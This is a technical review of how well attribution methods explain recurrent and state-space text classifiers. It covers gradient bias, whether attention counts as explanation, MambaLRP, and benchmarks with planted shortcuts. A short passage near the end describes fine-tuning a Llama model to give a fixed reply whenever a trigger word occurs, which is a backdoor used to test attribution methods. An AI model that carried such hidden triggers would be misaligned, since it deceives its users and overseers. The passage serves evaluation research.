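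That number is hard to interpret, however, because the overlap depends on the size of the scores. With $R_i$ for the score of entry $i$, the measure is

$$J = \frac{\sum_i \min(|x_i|, R_i)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|, R_i)}$$

An input might have entries of size 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, where the first two are signal and the last two are noise. A map that gives 0.01 to each signal entry and nothing to the noise has an overlap of 0.02/3, or 0.007. A map that gives 0.01 to each noise entry and nothing to the signal has the same overlap. Multiplying the first map by 100 raises its overlap to 0.67 without changing how the entries rank. When all the scores are small, the overlap therefore depends only on their total size, not on whether they are in the right place.

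The other rows of the table suggest that this matters in practice. Max pooling keeps each hidden unit's highest value across all steps, so a signal has a short path to the output wherever it occurs. The LSTM with max pooling was almost perfectly accurate, but its overlap never exceeded 0.002, even for a late signal. Distance from the end can't explain such a low overlap. The ordinary LSTM also reached only 0.019 with a late signal, where vanishing should hardly matter.

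The top of the scale is also unattainable, because the noise entries count in the denominator. Even a map with 1 for every signal entry and 0 for every noise entry would have an overlap of at most about 0.23 for an early or late signal and 0.29 for a middle one. The 0.10 to 0.12 for input-cell attention is therefore closer to the highest possible overlap than it looks.

Ismail and colleagues also report a distance between the map and the correct answer, which is exactly 1 for a blank map and was 1.003 for the LSTM with the middle signal. If no signal entry scores above 1, a distance above 1 means that the noise received more of the total score than the signal. A uniform map would also produce this result, because most entries are noise. The LSTM map they print for one middle-signal sequence is clearer evidence, since it shows scores only in the last few steps.

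### Brain scans with a rest period

In a better test, an LSTM had to identify which task people were performing from their brain scans. In one version, each recording continued into a rest period after the task. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so the useful evidence had to come from the task period. Yet more than 70% of the features in the LSTM's top-scoring tenth came from the rest period.

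Ismail and colleagues then removed features and measured how much accuracy fell. Removing the tenth of features that scored highest in the LSTM's own gradient map lowered its accuracy by 2%. Removing the features that scored highest in a different network, which used input-cell attention, lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6%. The LSTM's own map was therefore a worse guide to which features affected its accuracy than the other network's map. This comparison depends only on the ranking of the features, not on the size of their scores.

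The gradients may still have measured the LSTM's sensitivity correctly. An LSTM can be sensitive to small changes in the last few steps even if those steps contain nothing useful, just as adding "Wonderful" to the end of a short review can change a prediction. The error is to treat that sensitivity as a list of the evidence the LSTM used.

None of these inputs were texts. The artificial signals lasted 30 or 40 steps, whereas a review may contain just one decisive word. Many reviews are also much shorter than 100 words, so the gradient has fewer steps over which to shrink.

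The bidirectional result also may not apply to text classifiers. A network that reads in both directions should find an early signal easily, because the backward LSTM reads it near the end, but this one performed at chance. Perhaps its classifier used the joined states at the last position, where the backward LSTM has read only one step. A text classifier that joins the two *final* states has a short path to each end of the text, so the words in the middle would be the most likely to lose their scores.

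### Two remedies that change the network

Input-cell attention changes what the LSTM reads. At each step the cell normally receives only $x_t$. With this design, it receives a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far. If the rows of $X_t$ are the inputs $x_1$ to $x_t$, the network computes

$$A_t = \text{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^\top)\big), \qquad M_t = A_t X_t$$

and passes $M_t$ to the cell in place of $x_t$. Each row of $A_t$ holds one set of weights that sum to 1, and in the experiments Ismail and colleagues averaged the resulting rows of $M_t$ into a single vector. The last step now reads every earlier input directly, so the gradient has a route back that avoids the long product of forget gates.

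This also makes it a different classifier. It got 100% on the early signal, where the ordinary LSTM got 53.4%, so its map can't explain what the ordinary LSTM did. But when the signal's position varied between sequences, it got only 77.6%, while an LSTM with self-attention, which takes a weighted average of the hidden states, got 100%.

Combining the two kinds of attention seems to have produced the opposite bias. The overlap was 0.124 for an early signal but only 0.014 for a middle or late one. A likely reason is that an early input enters the mixture at every later step, so it has many more routes to the output than a late input.

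Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, leave the architecture alone and change the training. For each example $X$, they find the inputs with the smallest gradients, replace them to get $\tilde X$, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(X), y\big) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(f(X) \,\|\, f(\tilde X)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the network gives the same probabilities for both versions and grows as the probabilities move further apart. In text, the method replaces each low-scoring word with a copy of the previous high-scoring word, which keeps the length the same. The network thus learns not to depend on words with small gradients.

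The method made a modest difference to bidirectional LSTMs on text. Ismail and colleagues selected the top-scoring 1% to 50% of words by gradient and averaged the results. On film reviews, deleting the selected words lowered the probability of the predicted label by 0.240 after the new training and by 0.200 after ordinary training. Keeping only those words lowered it by 0.013 after the new training and by 0.042 after ordinary training. On a version of SNLI, however, the selected words preserved the prediction less well than random words, even after the new training. Keeping only the selected words lowered the probability by 0.387, compared with 0.366 for random words.

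The 2021 paper also reports that the new training removed the LSTM's bias towards late steps on three artificial datasets. But in a wider test on ten artificial datasets, the average precision of the LSTM's gradient scores was 0.113 below that of random scores with ordinary training and 0.119 below with the new training. Precision here is the share of top-scoring inputs that were part of the signal. Recall, the share of the signal that was among the top-scoring inputs, rose from slightly below random to slightly above with the new training. Integrated gradients did better, but their precision also stayed below random.

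Saliency-guided training rewards a network for making the same prediction from its high-scoring words alone. This works against the remedy of Feng and colleagues, who trained networks to be unsure when only a few words were left. The training is harmless if the high-scoring words are "boring" and "dull", but if the highest-scoring word in a question is "did", it would make the heatmap more accurate by making the network rely on "did" even more.

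### Attention weights belong to states

Many recurrent classifiers of the late 2010s had an attention layer, which seemed to offer an explanation without any gradients. Instead of using only the last state, the classifier gives each state a weight and adds up the weighted states:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp\big(v^\top \tanh(W h_t)\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(v^\top \tanh(W h_k)\big)}, \qquad s = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

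It then predicts the label from $s$. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so colouring each word by its $\alpha_t$ can seem reasonable.

But $\alpha_t$ is the weight of the state at word $t$, and in a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) that state depends on the whole text. In "not worth the time", the state at "time" may encode the negative sentiment of "not worth". The attention layer could give that state nearly all the weight, and the heatmap would then highlight "time", even though the network would have made the same prediction if the word had been "effort".

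Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, make this precise. The last layer is linear, so the final lead of one label over the other is the weighted average of the leads that each state would produce alone:

$$z = \sum_t \alpha_t z_t$$

Attention weights matter only when the states differ. Suppose the four states in the example give leads for "negative" of 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 and 3.0. The final lead is then between 2.9 and 3.1 whatever the weights are, and the confidence is about 0.95. If the leads are instead 6, 0, 0 and 0, the confidence is 0.998 with all the weight on the first state and 0.5 with all the weight on any other.

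Tutek and Šnajder found that in a BiLSTM trained on film-review sentences, a single hidden state gave the predicted label an average probability of 0.712 when the prediction was correct. On news articles, the average was 0.887. Most states evidently contained much of the information needed for the prediction, including those at words that had little to do with it.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

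In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with gradient scores using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. For film-review sentences that a BiLSTM labelled negative, $\tau$ averaged 0.40, or agreement on 70% of pairs. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple layer that processes each word separately, $\tau$ rose to 0.69.

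This fits their suspicion that the mismatch occurs because the recurrent states mix words together. But part of the rise is automatic, because they held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, which makes each word's gradient in the simple network proportional to its attention weight. The correlation with leave-one-out scores doesn't have this problem, and it was also higher for the simple network, by about 0.375 on average.

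In their best-known experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the states fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. In a negative film review, the network had put much of its attention on "waste". They found weights that favoured "was" and gave the same output, a 0.01 probability of "positive". Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. They found very different weights with nearly the same output for many examples in their datasets. The main exception was a medical task in which a few words reliably identify patients with diabetes. There, changing the weights on positive cases did change the prediction.

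Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that these alternative weights don't come from any trained network. Jain and Wallace chose them separately for each text, whereas a real attention layer computes the weights for every text from the same parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

To test whether the original weights mean anything, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simpler network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. The weights were fixed in advance, and the simple network learned only how to use the words. The table gives its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, with different sources for the weights:

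| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversary is a complete network trained to copy the LSTM's predictions while attending to different words. Its attention weights were much less useful than the LSTM's on three of the four tasks. So the LSTM's attention carries information about which words matter for the task, although on film-review sentences it was barely better than weighting all words equally.

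That does not show which words the LSTM itself relied on. The LSTM also computes its weights after reading the whole text, so they can pass some information about the context to the simple network. Even if the adversaries' weights were poor guides, one adversary scored 0.906 on full film reviews, slightly above the original LSTM's 0.902, with clearly different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation.

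The papers for and against attention as explanation disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the finding that attention correlates weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores, and that finding bears most directly on whether a highlighted word decided the prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) summarises further evidence against attention as explanation from Serrano and Smith, who altered attention weights and found that the largest ones often did not mark the states that mattered most. The weights may be easier to replace on some tasks than on others. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training an adversary did not produce different attention on question answering and entailment, though such weights may still exist.

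### Tying states to their words

If attention fails because the states mix words, one remedy is to make each state resemble its own word. Tutek and Šnajder add a penalty to the training loss for the distance between each state $h_t$ and the embedding $e_t$ of its word:

$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert_2^2$$

The constant $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They also tried a second training task, predicting masked words from their context, which requires the network's states to retain more information about individual words.

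Shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 much more with the penalty than without it. The drop was 18.0 points instead of 5.0 on film-review sentences, and 43.3 instead of 13.4 on full reviews. Without shuffling, the penalty lowered F1 by only 0.7 points on the sentences and 1.2 on the full reviews. It also reduced the average probability from a single state from 0.712 to 0.586 on the sentences, so fewer states were enough on their own to give the verdict.

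Stacking LSTM layers had the opposite effect. In a preliminary test with three layers, shuffling the weights lowered the ordinary network's score on film-review sentences by only 0.7 points, presumably because each layer mixes the words further. With the penalty, the score still fell by 13.9 points.

These results show that the predictions came to depend on the attention weights, which is necessary for the weights to explain anything. The weights may still not identify the words the classifier relied on, because the penalty discourages mixing words but doesn't prevent it, and a classifier has to mix words somewhere to interpret "not worth". Tutek and Šnajder also define a faithful weight as one on a word that a *person* would consider relevant, which is closer to the usual meaning of plausible. If a network relied on "free" to recognise bad book reviews, a high weight on "free" would be unfaithful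 by their definition, even though it correctly showed what the network used.

### State-space models

Recurrence has returned in state-space models, whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The best known is Mamba. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, write its central step as

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

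where the model computes $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$ and $C_t$ from the current input. $\bar{A}_t$ plays the part of the forget gate. Substituting the first equation into itself gives

$$y_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_T \Big(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} \bar{A}_k\Big) \bar{B}_t\, x_t$$

which has the same form as the sum for an LSTM's memory. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) derives a sum of this kind for the later version Mamba-2, in which the entries of $\bar{A}_k$ lie between 0 and 1, so the contributions of distant inputs decay exponentially.

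Measurements on language models match this. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) found that the tokens with the most influence on Mamba's last position were mostly the nearest ones. In Pythia, a family of transformers, tokens at the beginning also had high influence scores, and those in the middle had the lowest. Over nearby tokens, Mamba's scores fell exponentially faster than Pythia's.

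This pattern could be faithful, because distant tokens should get low scores if the model retains little information about them. Mamba's state passes from step to step without a $\tanh$. With the gates held fixed, a token's gradient × input within one layer is exactly its contribution to the output, so the light-switch problem can't arise there. We would need a test like the one with the brain scans to find out whether the scores for a whole Mamba model miss tokens that it uses.

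Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that gates cause a different distortion. Mamba multiplies the output of its recurrent step by a gate that also depends on the input. If the step's output and the gate both equal $x$, their product is $y = x \cdot x$. At $x = 3$, $y$ is 9 and the slope is 6, so the gradient × input score is 18, twice the value of $y$. The activation function and the input-dependent $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$ and $C_t$ cause further errors. In a 130-million-parameter Mamba model trained on film reviews, the sum of the word scores was often far from the output they were meant to explain.

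MambaLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to Mamba. It treats $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$, $C_t$ and part of the activation function as constants during the backward pass. At the final gate, it treats half of the product as constant, which lowers the score in the example from 18 to the correct 9. With these changes, gradient × input gives scores that add up to nearly the right total. In one negative review, the scores were concentrated on "so" and "disgusting".

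Scores can add up to the correct total and still be assigned to the wrong words. MambaLRP also leaves the product of $\bar{A}_k$ in place, so distant words still get low scores, which is correct if the model no longer retains information about them. But because MambaLRP holds the gates constant, its scores leave out any influence a word has through them. If "not" works mainly by changing how the gates process "worth", the score for "not" omits that effect.

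## Attribution methods tested where the right answer is known

Arras and colleagues found that an LSTM misclassified "it never fails to engage us", a line from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. In their heatmap, "fails" stood out, while "never" seemed to have no effect. The heatmap would look the same whether the LSTM ignored "never" or the attribution method missed its effect. The LSTM classified "never engages us" correctly, so it can use "never" in some sentences, but that doesn't show whether it did in this one.

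*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) calls this difficulty the blame problem and argues that it affects every kind of evaluation except tests on models simple enough for researchers to read the right explanation off them. To tell whether an explanation is wrong or the model is strange, researchers need a network whose decision process they already know.

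### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras and colleagues trained small LSTMs to pick two numbers out of a sequence and add them. Each position holds a pair of entries, one of which is zero. At two random positions the first entry holds a number that counts. Everywhere else the second entry holds a number that the LSTM should ignore. A short sequence with invented numbers might look like this:

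| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Second entry | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |

In one task, an LSTM adds two numbers, 0.9 at position 2 and 0.6 at position 5, so the right output is 1.5. In a second task, the LSTM subtracts the later number from the earlier one, so the right output is 0.3. An attribution should give 0.9 to position 2, 0.6 to position 5 (−0.6 for subtraction) and zero to the other positions.

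Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs for each task, each with a single hidden unit, on sequences of 4 to 10 positions and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14. The mean squared error on the test sequences stayed below 0.0001, so we know almost exactly what these networks compute, at least on sequences like those in the training data.

The table gives the share of the total score that each method assigned to the two numbers that determine the answer. For subtraction, it also gives the correlation between each number and its score, which should be 1 for the first number and −1 for the second.

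| Method | Addition: share | Subtraction: share | Correlation, first number | Correlation, second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 99.68% | 98.3% | 0.98 | −0.99 |
| LRP-all | 99.95% | 99.3% | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Occlusion | 99.82% | 25.4% | 0.99 | −0.69 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.92% | 49.4% | −0.26 | −0.50 |
| LRP-half | 54.09% | 42.3% | 0.08 | −0.29 |
| LRP-prop | 18.14% | 15.0% | 0.03 | −0.08 |

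The three LRP methods are versions of layer-wise relevance propagation that differ in how they divide relevance between a signal and the gate that multiplies it. LRP-all gives all the relevance to the signal. LRP-half splits it equally, and LRP-prop divides it in proportion to the two values, so a gate of 0.9 multiplying a signal of 0.3 would receive three quarters of the relevance. On subtraction, LRP-prop did no better than spreading the score evenly over all the positions, which would put about 15% on the two correct ones. Readers can therefore tell little about the quality of a layer-wise relevance propagation method without knowing its rule for gates.

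Addition is the easier task because a network can solve it by summing the first entries in any order. For subtraction it has to keep track of which number came first, which an LSTM does with its gates. Arras and colleagues think that contextual decomposition failed because the gates were saturated, which makes the method's linear approximation of them inaccurate. They suggest that occlusion failed because the LSTM was trained only on inputs with two numbers, so its output was unreliable when one was missing.

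That reason for occlusion's failure fits the two positions that count, but three quarters of the score went to the others, and blanking one of those leaves both numbers in place. The blank itself is a more likely cause. Every position in the training data had one non-zero entry, so the LSTM was never trained on a pair of zeros, and its gates may respond to one in odd ways. If so, occlusion correctly measured how the output changes when a pair of zeros appears. This is the familiar out-of-distribution objection, and the error is visible here because the right answer is known.

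The test favors gradient × input because the right output is a plain sum or difference, and for such a function the gradient times the input is exactly the right score. Arras and colleagues call the task a necessary but not sufficient test.

### Deleting words from film reviews

Nobody knows the right scores for the words in a real film review, so in their next experiment Arras and colleagues deleted words and measured the effect on accuracy. The classifier was a bidirectional LSTM that chose between five sentiment labels and was right 46.3% of the time. They took the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words, scored each word for the true label, and deleted up to three words per sentence. Where the LSTM had been right, they deleted the highest-scoring words first and measured how far accuracy fell. Where it had been wrong, they started with the lowest-scoring words, which mostly count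 against the true label, and measured how far accuracy rose.

They report the results on a relative scale. With $\Delta$ for the change in accuracy, a method scores

$$100 \times \frac{\Delta_{\text{method}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}{\Delta_{\text{occlusion}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}$$

Suppose deleting random words lowers accuracy by 10 points and deleting the words occlusion selects lowers it by 60. If deleting the words another method selects lowers accuracy by 43 points, that method scores 66.

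| Method | Highest-scoring words first | Lowest-scoring words first |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (change in probability) | 100 | 100 |
| LRP-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion (change in raw score) | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| Gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP-half | −3 | 3 |

Occlusion and contextual decomposition score well above gradient × input here, even though they failed the subtraction test that gradient × input passed. The standard deviations in the first column go up to 16 points, so the top four methods are effectively tied.

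Occlusion scores high partly because of the test's design. Its probability version scores 100 by definition, and the test, like those Pham and colleagues examined, favours a method that alters the text in the same way. Arras and colleagues chose occlusion as the upper reference for this reason. They deleted the words outright, but report similar results when they set the embeddings to zero. The close scores of LRP-all and contextual decomposition are more informative, because neither method was built for the test.

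Perhaps contextual decomposition recovered because sentiment is more like addition than subtraction. The LSTMs of Maheswaranathan and colleagues hardly beat a classifier that ignores word order, and a method that can only handle sums may do well enough on a network that mostly adds up words.

The second column matters for input reduction, which also deletes the lowest-scoring words. Feng and colleagues chose those words by gradient × input and reported that it picked the same words as an exhaustive search. In this test, the score for gradient × input was less than a third of the way from random deletion's to occlusion's. The networks and tasks were different, and Feng and colleagues recomputed the scores after every deletion, while Arras and colleagues computed them only once. Still, exact leave-one-out scores would be safer for repeating input reduction on a sentiment classifier.

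### LSTMs programmed by hand

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, did without training altogether and set every weight by hand. The simplest of the four networks reads a string of the letters a and b and answers "true" if there are more a's than b's. It has one hidden unit. All its gates stay at practically 1, so it forgets nothing, and the new material at each step is

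$$g_t = \tanh\big(0.5\,(x_{t,a} - x_{t,b})\big)$$

where $x_{t,a}$ is 1 if letter $t$ is an a and 0 otherwise, and likewise for $x_{t,b}$. Each a adds 0.46 to the memory and each b subtracts 0.46. For "aaabb" the memory runs 0.46, 0.92, 1.39, 0.92, 0.46. The score for "true" is the $\tanh$ of the last value, 0.43. "False" has a fixed score of about half that, so the network answers "true". If the letters balance, the memory ends at zero and "false" wins.

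Every letter moves the memory by the same amount, so Hao expected scores of roughly equal size, positive for a and negative for b. One can work out by hand what some of the methods return for "aaabb":

- Gradient × input gives 0.32 to each a and −0.32 to each b, exactly as expected. Integrated gradients also matched Hao's expectation.
- Occlusion gives 0.43 to each a, because without it the memory ends at zero. It gives only −0.30 to each b, because $\tanh$ flattens as the memory grows. The signs are right but the sizes differ.
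- The plain gradient, which Hao calls saliency, gives zero to every letter of every string. Hao adds up the entries of each letter's gradient, and here the two entries are equal and opposite. Arras and colleagues square the entries before adding them, which would have avoided the blank heatmap but lost the signs.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (with the LRP-all rule) gave a score only to the last b in "aabbb". The memory is back at zero after "aabb", so it contributes nothing to the next step and no relevance reaches the first four letters. In "bbbaa" the memory never returns to zero, so relevance should reach every letter. The heatmap therefore depends on the order of the letters, although the network's output does not.

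Hao tested this by opening the gates slightly less, so that the memory no longer cancelled exactly. With gates at 0.999, the network was still right on every test string, and the scores vanished in 22.0% of strings that contained a balanced beginning. With gates even closer to 1, this share rose to 99.8%.

Two further networks solve the same task. They output "true" if the string contains a before b, b before c, c before d, or d before c, with any number of letters in between. The first network uses counters. The input gate of its counter for "b after a" opens only after an a has appeared. The second simulates a finite-state machine. At each step it replaces the contents of its memory with only its current state and the latest letter. The fourth network processes brackets, keeps the unclosed ones on a stack and predicts which closing bracket must come next.

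| Method | Counting a's and b's | Letter pairs, by counters | Letter pairs, by states | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | all letters, opposite signs | letters in a pair | letters in a pair | last unclosed bracket |
| Occlusion | right signs, unequal sizes | mostly right | misled by blanks | inconsistent |
| Saliency | all zero | favours late letters | last letter only | all zero |
| Gradient × input | as expected | mostly right | last letter only | all zero |
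| Integrated gradients | as expected | mostly right | erratic | all zero |
| Relevance propagation | loses balanced beginnings | misses the first letter of a pair | last letter only | right bracket, often with others |

The two letter-pair networks give the same answer to every string, but their heatmaps look very different. In the counting version, the relevance propagation method LRP-all highlights the b of "acb" but assigns no relevance to the a, because the a only opens the gate and has no direct effect on the counter for "b after a". MambaLRP has the same weakness.

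Occlusion's trouble with the other version also comes from the blank. A vector of zeros resets this network to its starting state, so anything before the blank has no effect on the output. If the c in "aacb" is blanked out, the network effectively reads only "b" and outputs "false", so c gets a high score. Deleting the c instead leaves "aab", for which the answer is still "true", so leave-one-out by deletion would have correctly given c a score of zero.

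I don't think all the failures Hao reports count equally. In "aacb", either a can form a pair with the b, so removing one of them changes nothing. In the counting version, occlusion and gradient × input give both a's zero, which Hao treats as missing a relevant feature. But as with "wonderful" and "delightful", zero is accurate if the score is meant to measure the effect of leaving out one input. Even when we know the network completely, we can't decide what its heatmap should be without saying what a score is supposed to mean.

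Hao also ran a deletion test on these two networks, repeatedly removing the highest-scoring letter until no pair was left. Deletion is a fair test here because every string of letters is a valid input. For the counting version, deletion guided by integrated gradients removed 47.5% of the string on average, close to the best possible 42.7%, while random deletion removed 96.1%. Occlusion, gradient × input and relevance propagation gave figures of 62% to 66%. For the version with states, only occlusion (52.6%) clearly beat random deletion.

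Another result bears on the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. Hao made three counting versions of the letter-pair network with different internal weights. Their internal computations differed by less than 0.001 on real letters, but integrated gradients produced visibly different heatmaps for them. The method's path passes through inputs that no real string contains, such as half an "a", and the three networks can behave quite differently on those inputs.

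A trained LSTM is unlikely to have gates this extreme, so the share of blank heatmaps does not show what happens in practice. Hao warns that nobody knows in advance whether a trained network works more like a counter or a finite-state machine.

### Planting a shortcut in real text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, keep ordinary networks and real text but plant the answer in the training data. They invent two tokens, "#0" and "#1", that occur nowhere in the original texts, and insert them into copies of real examples under one of three rules:

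- Single token: "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- Token in context: the same, but only if a third invented token also occurs in the text.
- Ordered pair: both tokens occur, and the one that comes first gives the label.

The rule alone determines the labels of the new examples, which enlarge the training set by 20%. For the two-token rules, Bastings and colleagues also insert single tokens into some of the original examples without changing the labels, so that one token alone does not predict the label.

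They then check that the network uses the rule. On a test set where every text contains the shortcut, the LSTMs trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.8% of the time. LSTMs trained on the original data were right 50% of the time on the same texts, so nothing else in those texts indicates the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points.

A good attribution method should rank the planted tokens first. Precision is the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting only the top token for the single-token rule and the top two otherwise. The table shows precision averaged over three datasets: short film-review sentences, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The LSTM is bidirectional and has an attention layer.

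| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
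| LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

For the LSTM, three of the methods find a single planted token essentially every time. Pairs of planted tokens are harder to find. The gradient norm scores close to 0.5 on them, about what it would score if it found one token of each pair and missed the other.

The worst result, which averages hide, was for gradient × input on full film reviews with the context rule. Its precision was 0.35, and finding both tokens required going 212 places down the ranking on average, compared with 161 for a random ranking. A plausible reason is that the method gives signed scores. If the gradient gives one of the two tokens a negative score, that token ranks near the bottom, below hundreds of words that have no effect.

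The best attribution method differs between the LSTM and BERT. The gradient norm is nearly perfect on BERT and mediocre on the LSTM, while the reverse is true for gradient × input. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections carry signals past each layer unchanged.

### Settings that change the verdict

Attribution methods with the same name can reduce a word's gradient to one score in different ways, and the choice can greatly change the result. On short film-review sentences with a single planted token, precision for the LSTM was 0.95 with the norm, 0.28 with the mean and 1.00 with the dot product (gradient × input). The mean does badly because positive and negative entries cancel, which is also why Hao's saliency maps were blank. Hao's poor verdict on saliency therefore applies largely to adding up signed entries. The norm gave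 almost the same results whether it squared the entries or took their absolute values.

Switching from the raw output to the probability changed the results only for integrated gradients. This is expected because using the probability multiplies each gradient by $p(1-p)$, which does not change the ranking within a text unless a method combines gradients from several points, where the factor differs. For the LSTM on full reviews with a single token, the switch cut the precision of integrated gradients from 0.99 to 0.78.

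The baseline mattered most for BERT. On short sentences with a single token, integrated gradients had a precision of 0.29 with zero vectors as the baseline and 0.71 with BERT's mask token. Taking 1,000 steps along the path instead of 100 rarely helped. LIME needed a fairly large number of altered copies. On toxic comments with the context rule, its precision for the LSTM rose from 0.58 with 100 copies to 0.84 with 1,000, and hardly changed with more.

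### How far planted answers can be trusted

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this protocol as valuable because it supplies a known answer about what the model relies on, which human annotations of important words can't do. The check by Bastings and colleagues establishes that the LSTM follows the rule, but not that both tokens of a pair matter in every text. If a review is already glowing and the planted pair also indicates "positive", the network might well predict "positive" without the context token. Bastings and colleagues partly addressed this problem with another test set, in which the shortcut always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results. However, all their figures come from one training run per model.

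A planted token that always determines the label is also an extreme case. Real clues are more like "free" in the Kindle reviews, which only makes one label more likely. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) criticizes earlier tests for this and builds a dataset with weaker shortcuts whose effect is known.

### Which methods pass which tests

The table covers LSTMs only. A dash means that none of the three papers ran the test.

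| Method | Addition | Subtraction | Counting letters | One planted token | Two planted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | pass | pass | pass | pass | partial |
| Integrated gradients | – | – | pass | pass | partial |
| LIME | – | – | – | pass | partial |
| LRP-all | pass | pass | partial | – | – |
| Occlusion | pass | fail | partial | – | – |
| Contextual decomposition | pass | fail | – | – | – |
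| Gradient, norm | fail | fail | – | partial | partial |

Gradient × input has the best record, which is surprising for a method that needs so little compute. I would not rely on it alone, because it passed on tasks where the output is close to a sum or where one token determines the output. It returned nothing for the bracket network and was well behind the leaders in the deletion test on real sentences. LRP-all did well on both arithmetic and deletion, but it can't credit a word for opening a gate. LRP-half and LRP-prop failed even at addition, so there is little reason to use them on LSTMs.

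Occlusion probably fails at subtraction and on the letter pairs because it replaces the word with a zero vector, which the network has not seen before. The remedy is to replace the word with something the network has seen, or to delete it. The score then at least has a simple meaning, since it measures how the output changes without the word.

The most useful way to test attribution methods for a particular classifier is the one Bastings and colleagues recommend to developers. The developer decides what kind of shortcut to look for, plants a similar one in a copy of the training data, trains the same architecture on that copy, and checks which method finds it.

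### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Most newer tests with known answers don't use recurrent networks. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pairs artificial datasets with hand-built networks that each isolate one kind of behaviour. One network computes a logical OR of its ten inputs. On this network, integrated gradients had a mean squared error of 0.000 against the expected scores, while gradient × input had an error of 3.287. However, the expected scores come from setting inputs to a baseline value, and there is more than one reasonable way to divide credit among the inputs of an OR.

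KernelSHAP had an error of 0.352 on the OR network, compared with 0.010 for Shapley value sampling. Both methods estimate Shapley values, so the gap must come from the estimation. When a heatmap labelled "SHAP" looks poor, the first thing to check is therefore how many samples it used.

The benchmark also exposed a bug in the popular Captum library's version of DeepLIFT, a method that passes scores backwards through a network. When Lee and colleagues ran it on one hand-built network, its error was 62.9 because Captum applied a normalisation step to the wrong kind of output. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. On an ordinary trained network, nobody could have distinguished this bug from odd behaviour by the model.

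For text, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters to give one fixed reply whenever a trigger word occurs in the prompt. They made two versions. The second responds to the trigger more reliably but is worse at everything else. The table gives the share of the score that fell on the trigger word.

| Method | First version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.078 | 1.000 |
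| Shapley value sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Leave-one-out is perfect on the second version, as it should be when a single word decides the reply. Integrated gradients, which did well on planted tokens in LSTMs, is close to useless. Lee and colleagues point out that its path runs between two words, through points that match no real input. On the first version, every method scores near zero. They may all have failed, or the model may not have depended on the trigger as strongly as intended, in which case the right answer wasn't really known.

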